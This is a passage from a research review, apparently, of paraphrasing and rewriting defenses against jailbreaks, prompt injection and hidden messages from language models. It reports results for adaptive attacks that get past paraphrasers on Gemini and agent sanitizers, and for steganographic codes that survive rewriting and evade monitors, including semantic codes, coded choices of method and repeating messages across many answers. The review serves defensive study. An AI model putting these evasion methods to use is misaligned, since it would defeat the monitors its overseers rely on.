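| One paraphrase by a second model | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72.2% |
| SmoothLLM with swapped characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 58.7% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76.0% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Vote over rewrites chosen by the network | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84.4% |

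Voting over paraphrases did no better against the readable attacks than a single paraphrase, probably because most paraphrases of a role-play prompt still work. Summaries stopped more of the readable attacks, as one would expect of a rewrite that can discard the story around a request, but they also reduced answer quality more. A summary can still leave parts of an attack in place. In one example from Ji and colleagues, a role-play prompt is set in a world where crime is legal. The summary dropped that claim but kept the role and the demand that the reply begin agreeably.

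The network achieved the best balance between safety and quality. But Ji and colleagues had trained it on other GCG and PAIR prompts, so the 26 percent against AutoDAN is a fairer measure of how it handles an unfamiliar attack.

Backtranslation reconstructs the prompt from the target model's answer. The target first answers as usual. A second model receives only that answer and infers the request behind it, choosing the most harmful candidate if several are plausible. If the target refuses the inferred request, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, argue that attackers have much less control over the answer than over the prompt. Harmless answers reach the user unchanged unless the check wrongly triggers a refusal. To reduce such errors, the method ignores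 an inferred request if the target would have been unlikely to give the original answer to it.

Backtranslation outperformed paraphrasing mainly on readable attacks. AutoDAN succeeded 96 percent of the time on undefended Vicuna-13B, 70 percent with paraphrasing and 4 percent with backtranslation. Against GPT-3.5, a set of persuasion-based prompts succeeded 92 percent of the time with no defense, 62 percent with paraphrasing and 30 percent with backtranslation. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a GPT-4 judge gave the response the maximum harmfulness score of 10, so a response scored 9 counted as a successful defense.

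### Results on later models

Since 2025, paraphrasing has mostly appeared as a baseline in papers that propose something else, whose authors have little reason to tune it. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Vicuna-7B and Llama 2. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of GCG from 100 to 20 percent and that of PAIR from 88 to 26 percent. AutoDAN fell only from 88 to 70 percent, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, stayed at 100. A perplexity filter stopped GCG but had no effect on the other attacks. Paraphrasing seemed to have little effect on harmless prompts, of which Vicuna answered 95.3 percent instead of 97.8. *CCFC* (2025) lists the same success rates for paraphrasing against the four attacks the two papers share, on both models, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

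Both of those target models date from 2023. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five suffix attacks on models that included the newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. They did not test paraphrasing, but they did test two related defenses. The average attack success rate was 53 percent with no defense, 36 percent with a perplexity filter and 23 percent with SmoothLLM, which added an average delay of 39 seconds. WildGuard, a model that classifies prompts before they reach the target, reduced average success to about zero and added 2.3 seconds. GCG had become a weak attack on Llama 3, with a 7 percent success rate. A different search method reached 85 percent on the same model, and the perplexity filter caught none of its attacks.

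The best and most recent result for paraphrasing comes from *SoK*, in which Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on 50 AdvBench requests against Llama 3.1. Paraphrasing reduced the average success rate from 34 to 0.67 percent, and no attack exceeded 2 percent. AutoDAN fell from 76 percent to zero and DeepInception from 42 percent to zero, although both had largely survived paraphrasing on Vicuna. GCG had failed every time even without a defense, so it did not contribute to the improvement. Of the 16 defenses compared, only one allowed a lower average success rate, and it rejected every harmless prompt in a separate test.

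That separate test used XSTest, which sets harmful requests beside harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. None of these prompts contained a jailbreak:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B with paraphrasing | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 4B with paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 2.5% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless requests refused | 8.0% | 33.2% | 2.4% | 18.8% |
| Usefulness of answers | 76.0% | 47.0% | 76.4% | 48.3% |
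| Response time | 14 s | 41 s | 72 s | 131 s |
| Tokens used | 298 | 1,097 | 2,286 | 4,224 |

With paraphrasing, the Llama system refused a third of the harmless requests in XSTest. Some of its success against jailbreaks may therefore come from a general increase in refusals rather than better recognition of the attacker's intent. The refusal rate on everyday prompts is probably lower, since XSTest is designed to provoke mistaken refusals. But Yang and colleagues also used XSTest and found a loss of only 2.5 points on Vicuna, so the effect on harmless requests evidently depends a great deal on the models and the setup.

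The first row of the table is more troubling because paraphrasing made both models more likely to answer a plainly harmful request, possibly by putting blunt requests into milder words. The numbers for Llama 3.1 are small, about 13 answers out of 200 instead of 5, but Qwen3.5 changed in the same direction. According to the figures from Mia and colleagues, paraphrasing on Llama 3.1 prevents about 33 harmful answers per 100 jailbreak attempts and causes about 4 per 100 plain harmful requests. If plain harmful requests outnumbered jailbreaks by more than about eight to one, paraphrasing would increase the total number of harmful answers. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of requests.

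### What a fixed attack leaves untested

Nearly any change to a prompt weakens a GCG attack, because GCG selects its suffix for its effect on one exact input. Robey and colleagues estimate that it makes roughly 256,000 queries to find one suffix. In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, voting over copies of the prompt with their verbs changed to the past tense cut GCG's success rate from 100 to 22 percent, almost as far as a single paraphrase did. Correcting the spelling cut it to 14 percent. The drop from 79 to 5 percent in the original experiment is therefore weak evidence for paraphrasing in particular. Readable attacks distinguish better between defenses, and against them, the results for paraphrasing range from no effect to complete success, depending on the target.

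Differences in scoring make these results harder to combine. Robey and colleagues found that when they altered a prompt heavily, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several automated judges are known to count such replies as jailbreaks. A paraphraser that garbles a prompt could score worse as a defense for the same reason, while the strict threshold used by Wang and colleagues would improve its score.

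Experimenters sometimes keep the attack fixed for technical reasons. GCG and AutoDAN require the probability of a chosen reply. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks only on undefended models because, they explain, a defense made of several models in sequence doesn't provide that probability. Fixed attacks also resemble some real attacks, since some users copy jailbreaks from public collections, and Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker usually won't know which rewriter a company uses. The success rates above are reasonable estimates for such users, but they are of little use for predicting the success of an attacker who can send prompts through the rewriter, read the replies and keep the wordings that still work.

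## Tests in which the attacker knows the prompt will be rewritten

An attacker needs only one prompt that works and can throw away all the failures. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by its worst case, the best attack that anyone can find against it. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, express this with a defense success rate (DSR), the share of attack attempts that produce nothing unsafe. For a set of possible attacks A,

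strength of the defense = the minimum of DSR(A) over all A

The result for any single attack is only an upper bound on a defense's worst-case strength. A defense that stops 99 percent of GCG suffixes may stop far fewer of the prompts produced by another attack.

In an adaptive evaluation, unlike a fixed one, experimenters optimize the attack with the defense in place, which can produce very different results. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind researchers used 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimized against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 percent of the time on that model but only 18 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. When the researchers optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, one of them succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in one scenario. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025)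 argue in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* that earlier studies had not properly tested such defenses against both existing and adaptive attacks, and that the defenses work less well than their inventors reported.

An adaptive evaluation also gives only an upper bound on a defense's strength. If the search for an attack fails, the defense may be strong, or the search may have been poor.

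### A forbidden word

When a jailbreak gets past a defense, it can be hard to tell whether the defense used a poor definition of harmful output or failed to enforce a good one. Kim and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by using a trivial definition, under which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple."

ChatGPT wrote 3,552 questions that invite the word "purple," such as what color red and blue make, and 285 of them were kept for testing. Three small open models avoided the word on only 11 to 15 percent of the test questions. After further training on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable answers, all three avoided it every time. When GCG suffixes were added to the questions, the trained models avoided it at most 3.5 percent of the time.

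Kim and colleagues next put a paraphraser in front of the trained models. It was ChatGPT with a one-line instruction, much as in the original experiment by Jain and colleagues. The table gives the share of answers without the forbidden word:

| Trained model, with paraphraser | Ordinary questions | GCG suffixes | Attack designed for the paraphraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-IT | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
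| Vicuna | 100% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Llama-2-chat | 100% | 99.6% | 17.9% |

The paraphraser looked nearly perfect against the fixed attack. When the attacker planned for paraphrasing, the paraphraser no longer deleted the suffix, and most attacks succeeded. The paraphraser is also a model that takes the attacker's text as input, so that text can influence what it writes.

The attacker in this experiment knew everything about the system, including the model's weights, and the models are old. But Kim and colleagues broke the defense with very little effort, and a realistic definition of harm should be harder to enforce than a ban on one word.

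Only a check on the output worked. A program that searches each answer for "purple" will find the word if it is there, whatever the prompt contained. The 2026 paper *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* reports a similar result for secrets a model was supposed to keep. An attacking model revised its methods over hundreds of rounds against nine defense configurations. Every defense that relied on the target model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the responses before delivery.

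However, output checks depend on a good definition of what counts as harmful. Kim and colleagues used a classifier trained to recognize harmful text to filter a model's answers to a reading-comprehension test. The classifier rejected 64.3 percent of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8 percent.

### Paraphrasing what Gemini retrieves

Google's study is the most detailed adaptive test of a paraphraser on a commercial model. A separate language model reworded retrieved emails and calendar entries from outsiders before Gemini read them.

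In the main test, a user asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to summarize a meeting invitation that contained the attacker's instructions. The user's passport number appeared earlier in the conversation. The attack succeeded only if Gemini issued a working command that copied the number into the calendar event. The attacker knew neither the number nor the conversation, so one injected text had to work across many conversations it had not been optimized on.

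The researchers used three automated attacks. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, has a language model write readable instructions and judges them only by the target's replies. Actor Critic also produces readable text, but it uses the probability that the target assigns to the reply the attacker wants. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction, so it resembles GCG. The success rates below are for the best text that each attack found:

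| Attack | No defense | Paraphrasing, fixed attack | Paraphrasing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |

Adaptation restored nearly all of TAP's success but made the other two attacks less successful. An informed attacker can always go back to the fixed version, so the worst case for each attack is the higher of its two results, which is 95.2 percent for TAP, 53.0 percent for Actor Critic and 17.6 percent for Beam Search. Google's researchers suspect that some defenses give the search noisy feedback without making the model any safer. A paraphraser could well do this, since a small improvement in the attacker's text may disappear when another model rewords it.

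Of the eight defenses in the comparison, only one did worse than paraphrasing against adaptive TAP. That defense gave Gemini a description and examples of prompt injections, and TAP succeeded 98.4 percent of the time. With a warning placed after the retrieved text, TAP succeeded 10.8 percent of the time. TAP's lowest success rate, 3 percent, was against a classifier that compared Gemini's response with the user's request. The classifier never saw the retrieved text, so the attacker could influence it only through Gemini's response.

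An earlier round of tests on Gemini 1.5 was much more favorable to paraphrasing. The attacks were not adapted to the defense, and the injected text was in an email. On the Flash version, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the Actor Critic attack from 97.6 to 1 percent and of Beam Search from 84.4 percent to zero. TAP still succeeded 40 percent of the time on Flash and 36.4 percent on the larger Pro version, although the researchers describe the results as close to zero across all attacks. They warn that results on Gemini 1.5 often failed to carry over to Gemini 2.0.

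### Quality, delay and refusals

The researchers measured paraphrasing's effect on harmless text using 1,000 spam emails that contained no attack. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each email under ten different prompts, and an automatic rater scored the 10,000 summaries. The average score was 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. Higher scores are better, but Google doesn't give the ends of the scale, so the scores can't be read as percentages. The difference of 0.018 is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.08, and Google calls it minimal.

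Paraphrasing did no measurable harm on this task, but the task is easy. A summary of a spam email can be good even if the paraphraser dropped an order number or softened a condition. Google's researchers expect a significant loss on complicated, detailed prompts and say their data might not include such cases. An agent that has to pay a bill or copy a file path depends on such details.

Paraphrasing also adds a delay that is hard to avoid, because the main model has to wait for the new text. A company can run an input classifier at the same time as the main model and discard the answer if the classifier finds an attack. Google gives no timings, but *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports them for a related rewriter that processes every result an agent receives from its tools. With GPT-4o, a set of harmless tasks took 1,697 seconds instead of 511, or 3.3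 times as long. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it took 1.7 times as long.

The paraphraser may also act as an extra filter by refusing to reword text that looks malicious, as in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Google's researchers warn that this can cause problems if the paraphraser is stricter than the main model, but they don't report how often it refused. Under the Actor Critic attack, adding paraphrasing lowered the share of empty responses from Gemini 1.5 Flash from 7.8 to 2.1 percent. Spotlighting, a defense that inserts marker tokens throughout the untrusted text, raised it to 67.8 percent.

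### Other rewriters of retrieved text

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested a paraphraser on two agents built from small open models, with 100 attack cases. Each agent's own model did the paraphrasing. Strings optimized without the paraphraser succeeded 53 percent of the time on the Vicuna agent and 8 percent on the Llama 3 agent. Strings optimized with the paraphraser in place succeeded 79 and 54 percent of the time. Both rates are higher than the 56 and 9 percent that plain injected instructions, with no optimized string, achieved against the undefended agents.

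This attacker had full access to both the agent and the paraphraser, which few real attackers have. With that much access, an attacker can make even gibberish survive paraphrasing. Readable text can survive with much less knowledge, since TAP needed only Gemini's replies.

The Sanitizer, the rewriter that Bhagwatkar and colleagues timed, receives the user's task and a tool's output and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. It therefore goes beyond paraphrasing and discards some meaning on purpose, as a summarizer does. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 57.7 percent to zero. The agent completed 69 percent of its tasks under attack, up from 50, and 74 percent without an attack, down from 83. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks where performance had dropped repeatedly. They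 attributed the drop to the Sanitizer removing needed content in two of them, and to mistakes by the agent in the other seven, where the information was still there.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages, moving on only when the previous stage had failed. The usual benchmark attacks never succeeded. Ready-made deceptive templates succeeded in 12.5 percent of cases, and a model that revised its attacks over ten rounds, using feedback from the defense, added 17.5 percentage points. The total was 30 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove suspected injections. They write that the Sanitizer had a notable failure rate only in the last stage, which seems inconsistent with the 12.5 percent in the second. The 30 percent total is far below the 95.2 percent that TAP reached against Google's paraphraser. The comparison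 is loose because the models, tasks and attacks all differed, but it is consistent with the idea that a rewriter can protect better by dropping instructions than by rewording them.

The Sanitizer can drop instructions only if it recognizes them. In one failure, it flagged text in an unusual encoding in a hotel review as a possible danger. It then decoded the text into plain English, which made the attack easier to read, and passed it on. The agent made the booking the attacker wanted.

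Some sanitizers do not compose new text. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, delete the individual tokens that give instructions to an AI system. They report that this reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 34 to 3 percent without a loss of usefulness. *SPILLWAY* uses fixed rules, which leave the attacker no model to influence. However, one of these rules removes text in the template that a benchmark uses for its injections, and a real attacker has no reason to use that template. Stripping out a wide range of suspicious characters reduces attacks but also damages web addresses and file paths that the agent needs, according to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026).

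A system can also paraphrase the user's question before it searches for documents, in the hope that a malicious document written to match one wording will not appear in the results for another. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested this on 11 datasets. Rewording the question typically reduced the retrieval of malicious documents by less than 10 percent, and attackers who prepared for several wordings recovered the loss on every dataset. A search system that matches documents by meaning will find much the same ones for any faithful paraphrase.

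### Why fluent attacks survive

Paraphrasing lowered the success rate of fixed attacks on Gemini 2.0 by 81 percentage points for Beam Search, 44 for Actor Critic and 23 for TAP. Beam Search uses random tokens that, like GCG suffixes, depend on their exact form. A readable attack works largely through its instructions to the model, which a faithful paraphrase has to preserve.

The difference between random tokens and plausible instructions matters more once the attacker adapts. When a random token helps only in its exact place, the attacker gets little useful feedback from testing paraphrased versions. But if an instruction works because it sounds like a routine part of the user's task, many rewordings of it will sound routine too, and the attacker can gradually find the ones that work best.

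Wording still has some effect on how well readable attacks work. In a separate test on Gemini 2.0, Google's researchers searched for a more effective version of an instruction by varying only its spelling and capitalization. Its success rate rose from 4 to 32 percent on conversations not used in the search. A paraphraser would probably undo such gains, which may partly explain why it also weakens fixed readable attacks.

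Paraphrasing stopped nearly all of Actor Critic's attacks on Gemini 1.5, even though Actor Critic writes readable text. This is possibly because Actor Critic follows small changes in the target's probabilities, so it may settle on phrasings that suit one model and one exact input. TAP sees only the target's replies, so it may have to rely on cruder features that survive rewording. Google didn't test this explanation.

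### What a rewriter costs the attacker

Defenders of rewriting can reply that no single defense stops everything, and that a rewriter is worthwhile if it makes attacks take more effort. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue this for the Sanitizer, saying that an attacker needs much greater capability to get past it. Their evidence is that the simplest attacks failed and the adaptive ones succeeded less than a third of the time. But the adaptive attacks involved ten rounds of revision by a language model, which is not much work for an attacker, and they don't estimate how much effort it takes.

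Google's counts of queries to Gemini are a closer measure of an attack's cost. In the calendar test, the best TAP attack took 4,320 queries to find without a defense and 1,080 with the paraphraser. The paraphraser probably didn't make the search easier, since each count only marks when a run happened to find its best text, and the success rates differ slightly. But the figures don't suggest that it made the search harder. Even if every query to Gemini also required an equally expensive call to the paraphraser, the adaptive attack would have needed only 2,160 calls. Google put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended model at less than $10.

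Paraphrasing was most effective against Beam Search, which already needed the most queries of the three attacks (125,188 without a defense). An attacker who gave up on Beam Search because of the paraphraser would switch to TAP, which needed fewer queries even before paraphrasing was added.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured more directly how much a detector delays attackers. It tested adaptive attacks on a web-browsing agent across 1,024 tasks, with and without a model that screened each page and blocked suspicious ones. The detector blocked 94.5 percent of the original malicious pages, but after up to 64 attempts per task, attackers had succeeded on 84.2 percent of tasks with the detector and 93.6 percent without it. No published test of a rewriter reports attackers' success by number of attempts, so it is unclear whether rewriting would delay them longer.

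The number of attempts also matters less if an attacker can reuse the result. Google optimized each injected text to work on many users' conversations, so an attacker can run the search once and then send the same email or invitation to thousands of people. A company might force attackers to repeat the search by changing its rewriter often, but these experiments didn't test that.

The evidence for combining defenses in general is stronger than the evidence for including a rewriter in the combination. Adaptive TAP succeeded 94.6 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 with its special training, and 10.8 percent of the time against Gemini 2.0 with the warning. When Google combined the training and the warning, the rate fell to 6.2 percent. Google didn't report a similar test with the paraphraser, and Zhan and colleagues tested each of their defenses alone.

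The benefit of an extra layer depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If a rewriter and an agent each resist half of all attacks, and their failures are unrelated, a quarter of the attacks get through. If the same attacks fool both, half get through and the rewriter adds nothing. Two language models may well share weaknesses. In one of the attacks that got past the Sanitizer, the rewriter removed an obvious decoy, but both it and the agent accepted a forged message as a legitimate request from the user.

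## Experiments that plant a message and try to read it after rewriting

A jailbreak either works or fails, so an attack success rate gives only a rough idea of how much of a text survives rewriting. Experimenters can measure this more exactly by planting a hidden message, rewriting the text, and counting how many bits of the message a decoder recovers. They also don't have to wait for a model to invent its own code.

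### Encode, rewrite, decode, score

Roger and Greenblatt introduced a four-step procedure in 2023. An encoder receives a question and a random string of bits, and writes an answer that hides the bits. A rewriter paraphrases the answer. A decoder with access to the encoder's method reads the paraphrase and tries to recover the bits. GPT-4 then scores the quality of the original and paraphrased answers by comparing each with a reference answer.

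Without the score, an encoder could pack a nonsensical answer with hidden data, and a rewriter could remove every message by returning no text. The bits are random so that the rewriter can't work out the message for itself, as it might with an intermediate step in a calculation.

The questions were 256 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 math problems. On the math problems, Roger and Greenblatt judged only the quality of the reasoning, not whether the final answer was right, since any paraphraser can copy an answer.

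The experiments tested six ways of hiding bits. Two came from watermarking, which shifts a model's word choices slightly in a pattern that software can detect later. A third encoded 4 bits in the choice among 16 opening sentences, and a fourth inserted a number unrelated to the question. In the last two, a model received 30 bits as six characters and had to choose where to put them, usually presenting them as an invented name or acronym. In one of these, the model first planned its code in a private scratchpad.

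GPT-4 did much of the encoding, and GPT-3.5 was the weaker, trusted rewriter. The encoders had help that a deployed model might not have, including human-written programs and a method shared with the decoder in advance. Roger and Greenblatt wanted encoders at least as good as any model working alone, so that the number of bits that survived rewriting would be an upper limit on what such a model could get through.

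### From decoding rate to bits

Let n be the length of the message in bits and f the fraction of answers from which the decoder recovers all of it. The capacity is then

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The last two terms are the uncertainty about the message that remains after decoding. If a 30-bit message comes through perfectly 5 percent of the time,

C = 30 − 0.05 × 4.32 − 0.95 × 30.07 ≈ 1.2 bits

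This is a little less than the simple average of 30 × 0.05, or 1.5 bits, because the decoder can't tell which attempts succeeded.

Capacity can be misleading because it is an average. A capacity of 2 bits per answer may mean that the whole 30-bit message arrives 8 percent of the time and nothing useful arrives otherwise. The average is the relevant measure for a model building up a large store of secret notes. But a model sending a single short instruction could repeat it in a hundred answers. About eight copies would arrive intact, and the decoder could recognize them because they would match, while the wrong guesses would mostly differ from one another.

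Roger and Greenblatt checked the formula against two other estimates. One treats each bit as a separate channel and badly underestimates the capacity of some methods. The other takes into account messages that arrive with only a few bits wrong. It produced the highest numbers, but mostly because of overfitting, since even random guesses score 0.1 bits. The choice of estimate made little difference to the results.

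### Two bits per answer

Before rewriting, some methods hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Rewriting reduced the capacity to less than 2 bits per answer in almost every case. Roger and Greenblatt give the length of a math answer as about 750 bytes, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, close to the 3 bits per kilobyte they report as their main result. Only the invented names and the scratchpad codes got more than 1 bit through rewriting, and these methods also damaged the answers most.

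The rewriter removed more of the planted message when it was given the question. One version received only the answer and had to keep all the information in it, which would include an unrelated number. The other version also received the question and had to keep only what was relevant to it, so it was partly summarizing and could leave the number out.

A rewriter that sees the question might ignore the answer and solve the problem from scratch. This would destroy any hidden message but also discard the stronger model's work. To test for this, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 write new reasoning with GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The paraphrases scored better than this new reasoning and kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5.

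On math, rewriting lowered quality very little compared with the gap between the two models. On the open-ended instructions, it reduced the scores of answers with no message in them by 8 percent. Roger and Greenblatt expect larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry. They estimated that the extra model added about 5 percent to the 2023 price of using GPT-4 and made each answer take about 50 percent longer.

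One of their published examples shows a distortion that a quality score would miss. The original answer to a probability question multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphrase gave the correct product, 1/208. The correction improves the answer, but it hides the first model's mistake from a monitor meant to check how that model reasons.

### An encoder that adapts

To deal with the invented names, Roger and Greenblatt tested the kind of evaluator they had proposed, and it caught the blatant cases. They then gave the encoder access to the same evaluator, and the encoder replaced any answer that looked suspicious with an ordinary one with no hidden message. This lowered the number of messages it could send, but an average of 2 bits per answer still remained readable after rewriting, with no penalty for suspiciousness and only a small loss of quality.

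This was the only form of adaptation they allowed. They left out jailbreaks aimed at the rewriter and codes that exploit structures it happens to copy, because their procedure assumes that the defender moves second and could train the rewriter to remove such weaknesses. But they only gave GPT-3.5 an instruction and left the training to future work, so the 2-bit figure depends on training that nobody had yet done. Google's results with prompt injections are a reason for caution, because there the attacker could search for text that a fixed paraphraser would pass on.

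Agents that communicate repeatedly can also adapt to rewriting without a deliberate search. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting messages in an established code cut their recovery from 98.8 to 45 percent and changed some facts. When agents could learn through rewritten messages from the start, recovery reached at least 75 percent.

A later measurement with the same formula was much higher. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, had a model hide one of eight colors in each sentence by adding nouns that people associate with the color. Each choice of color encodes 3 bits. A decoder named the right color 95.7 percent of the time before paraphrasing and 54.8 percent after, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Shportko estimates the capacity at about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after.

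The result probably differs from the 2023 figure because a noun that brings a color to mind usually adds to the sentence's meaning, so a paraphraser that keeps the meaning will often keep the image too. However, models from a single family did all the encoding, rewriting and decoding, and models that share associations may be unusually good at decoding each other's hints.

Whether 3 or 14 bits per kilobyte is too many depends on what the bits are for. Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting how much text a model can read at once. At 2 bits per kilobyte, a model that reads 100 kilobytes receives at most 200 hidden bits, too few to explain a complicated flaw in an operating system. At 14 bits per kilobyte, it could receive 1,400. They also suggest having models attempt a dangerous task with a limited number of openly exchanged bits, to find out how many the task requires. Neither method helps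 if AI systems need only a signal to act together, since a single bit could be enough.

### Six codes in loan summaries

In 2026, Anwar and colleagues tested which kinds of code survive rewriting, which a total in bits doesn't show. They used six codes, two for each of their three types of channel. The test was part of an argument against detecting encoded reasoning by retraining models on paraphrased text.

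Researchers trained a version of the open model Qwen3 on two separate tasks. One was to summarize a loan application and signal whether the applicant was English or Welsh without mentioning nationality. The other was to read a summary and predict whether the loan was accepted. In the invented data, nationality alone determined the outcome, so a model that could read the hidden signal could be right every time, while a model using only the applicant's finances could be right about 70 percent of the time.

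The same Qwen3 model, without the extra training, did the rewriting under two sets of instructions. The mild version had to keep every detail and standardize the style. The aggressive version had to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. Each rewrote 1,000 summaries per code, and the trained model then tried to predict the outcomes:

| Where the code was | Type | Original | Mild rewrite | Aggressive rewrite |
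|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | Structural | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | Structural | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| One of two words for employment | Syntactic | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | Syntactic | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or skeptical memo with invented risks | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Favorable or unfavorable reading of the same facts | Semantic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

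If two outcomes are equally common, a coin flip predicts the right one half the time. Accuracy near 50 percent therefore marks a destroyed signal. When errors are equally likely in both directions, a decoder with accuracy p receives

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per summary. This is 1 bit at 100 percent accuracy, 0.37 bits at 84 percent and zero at 50 percent.

The 38 percent in the table is a little misleading, because someone who knew that the decoder was wrong more often than right could reverse every prediction and be right 62 percent of the time. The aggressive rewrite left about 0.04 bits of the employment code, slightly more than it left of the code in active and passive sentences.

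A decoder that can no longer read the code could in principle use the applicant's finances instead and reach 70 percent accuracy. This decoder evidently didn't, probably because it had learned to rely on a code that was always right. But it may have partly used the finances with the two structural codes, so its accuracies of 61 and 74 percent there don't show exactly how much of the code survived.

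The mild rewriter destroyed one of the six codes. It didn't even change the capitalization of headings, which it could have done without altering the meaning. Its instructions were to make the style consistent but also to preserve the text's structure. The aggressive rewriter greatly weakened all four wording codes but barely affected the two codes in meaning. It couldn't have removed the last code without changing the summary's claims about the applicant.

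### What the aggressive rewrite damaged

To check whether rewriting preserved the content, Anwar and colleagues had a model compare 100 pairs of original and rewritten summaries for each code. It judged that the mild rewrite had degraded 3 percent of the summaries and the aggressive one 16 percent. For the employment code, it judged that the aggressive rewrite had degraded 24 percent. The same Qwen3 model had done the rewriting, so it may have missed the kinds of errors it tends to make.

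Some of the errors were serious. One summary gave annual expenses of $18,742, and the rewrite called them monthly, which made them twelve times as large. Another rewrite changed 12 years to "a decade and a half." Elsewhere, rewrites replaced an exact sum with "more than $11,000" or omitted it, and changed a full-time job to a permanent one.

These errors also changed decisions. Anwar and colleagues trained a second model on ordinary summaries without a code and had it judge 2,000 others before and after rewriting. Its overall accuracy fell only from 69 to 66 percent after the aggressive rewrite. But its accuracy rose from 71 to 74 percent on loans that should be accepted and fell from 67 to 59 percent on loans that should be rejected. The rewriter had blurred the high expenses and negative cash flow that justify a rejection. A bias like this matters more for oversight than the three-point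 overall drop suggests, because monitors are usually meant to detect problems.

The aggressive rewriter probably damaged the content because it changed so much of the wording. Between 68 and 84 percent of the word pairs in its output were new, compared with 27 to 54 percent for the mild one. Anwar and colleagues found no setting that both removed the wording codes and preserved the content, but they tried only two sets of instructions with one fairly small model. A more capable model might change the words without confusing months and years.

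### Messages in the choice of method

In *Hand and Brain*, Krzyzanowski and colleagues studied codes that depend on what a model decides to do. They built four examples. In the first, a synthetic example based on hard math problems, the message determined which method to use, and they could calculate the code's capacity exactly. For the other three, they trained small Qwen models to hide messages in the perspective of a summary, in the algorithm behind a Python program, and in the way a short story was told. Paraphrasing did not remove the message in any case they could measure.

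Their remedy is to have a small trusted model, the hand, make the decision instead. At each decision point, the hand writes the first few words of the next segment, and the strong untrusted model, the brain, continues from there. If the brain would have signaled something by solving a pair of equations by elimination, the hand might already have begun with "Substitute the first equation into the second." The hand has never seen the secret message, so its choice can't carry that message.

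In the math example, this cut the capacity from 2.13 to 0.08 bits per decision, with a task accuracy of 0.96. A free choice among four or five equally likely methods could carry about 2.13 bits. Over a hundred decisions, the brain could send 213 bits without the hand and 8 with it. The result held across four hands.

The evidence for the three trained models is weaker. Krzyzanowski and colleagues say that the hand introduced errors into the hidden messages with a minor loss of task accuracy, but that is far from showing a capacity close to zero. In the math example, a known codebook also made it possible to identify the decisions that mattered. In ordinary work, a developer would have to guess which decisions those are. A small model may also choose a poor method for a difficult problem, and the strong model would then have to work with it or abandon it. If the strong model can freely abandon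 the hand's opening, it regains the choice that the hand was supposed to take away.

The hand is not strictly a rewriter, because it acts before the text exists. It succeeds where a paraphraser can't because it is allowed to change the content. A rewriter allowed to change the content can also make progress if it knows what to look for. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) tested four open models and found that messages carried by patterns of reasoning survived a standard paraphrase better than messages carried by keywords. When they told the rewriter which pattern to flatten, the share of messages that arrived intact fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, though some still got through.

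### Sending a message and reasoning in secret

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers gave the encoder its message. To hide its reasoning, a model would have to produce the message itself, one step at a time, and read back each step to compute the next. A model that can encode a message it is given may not be able to do this.

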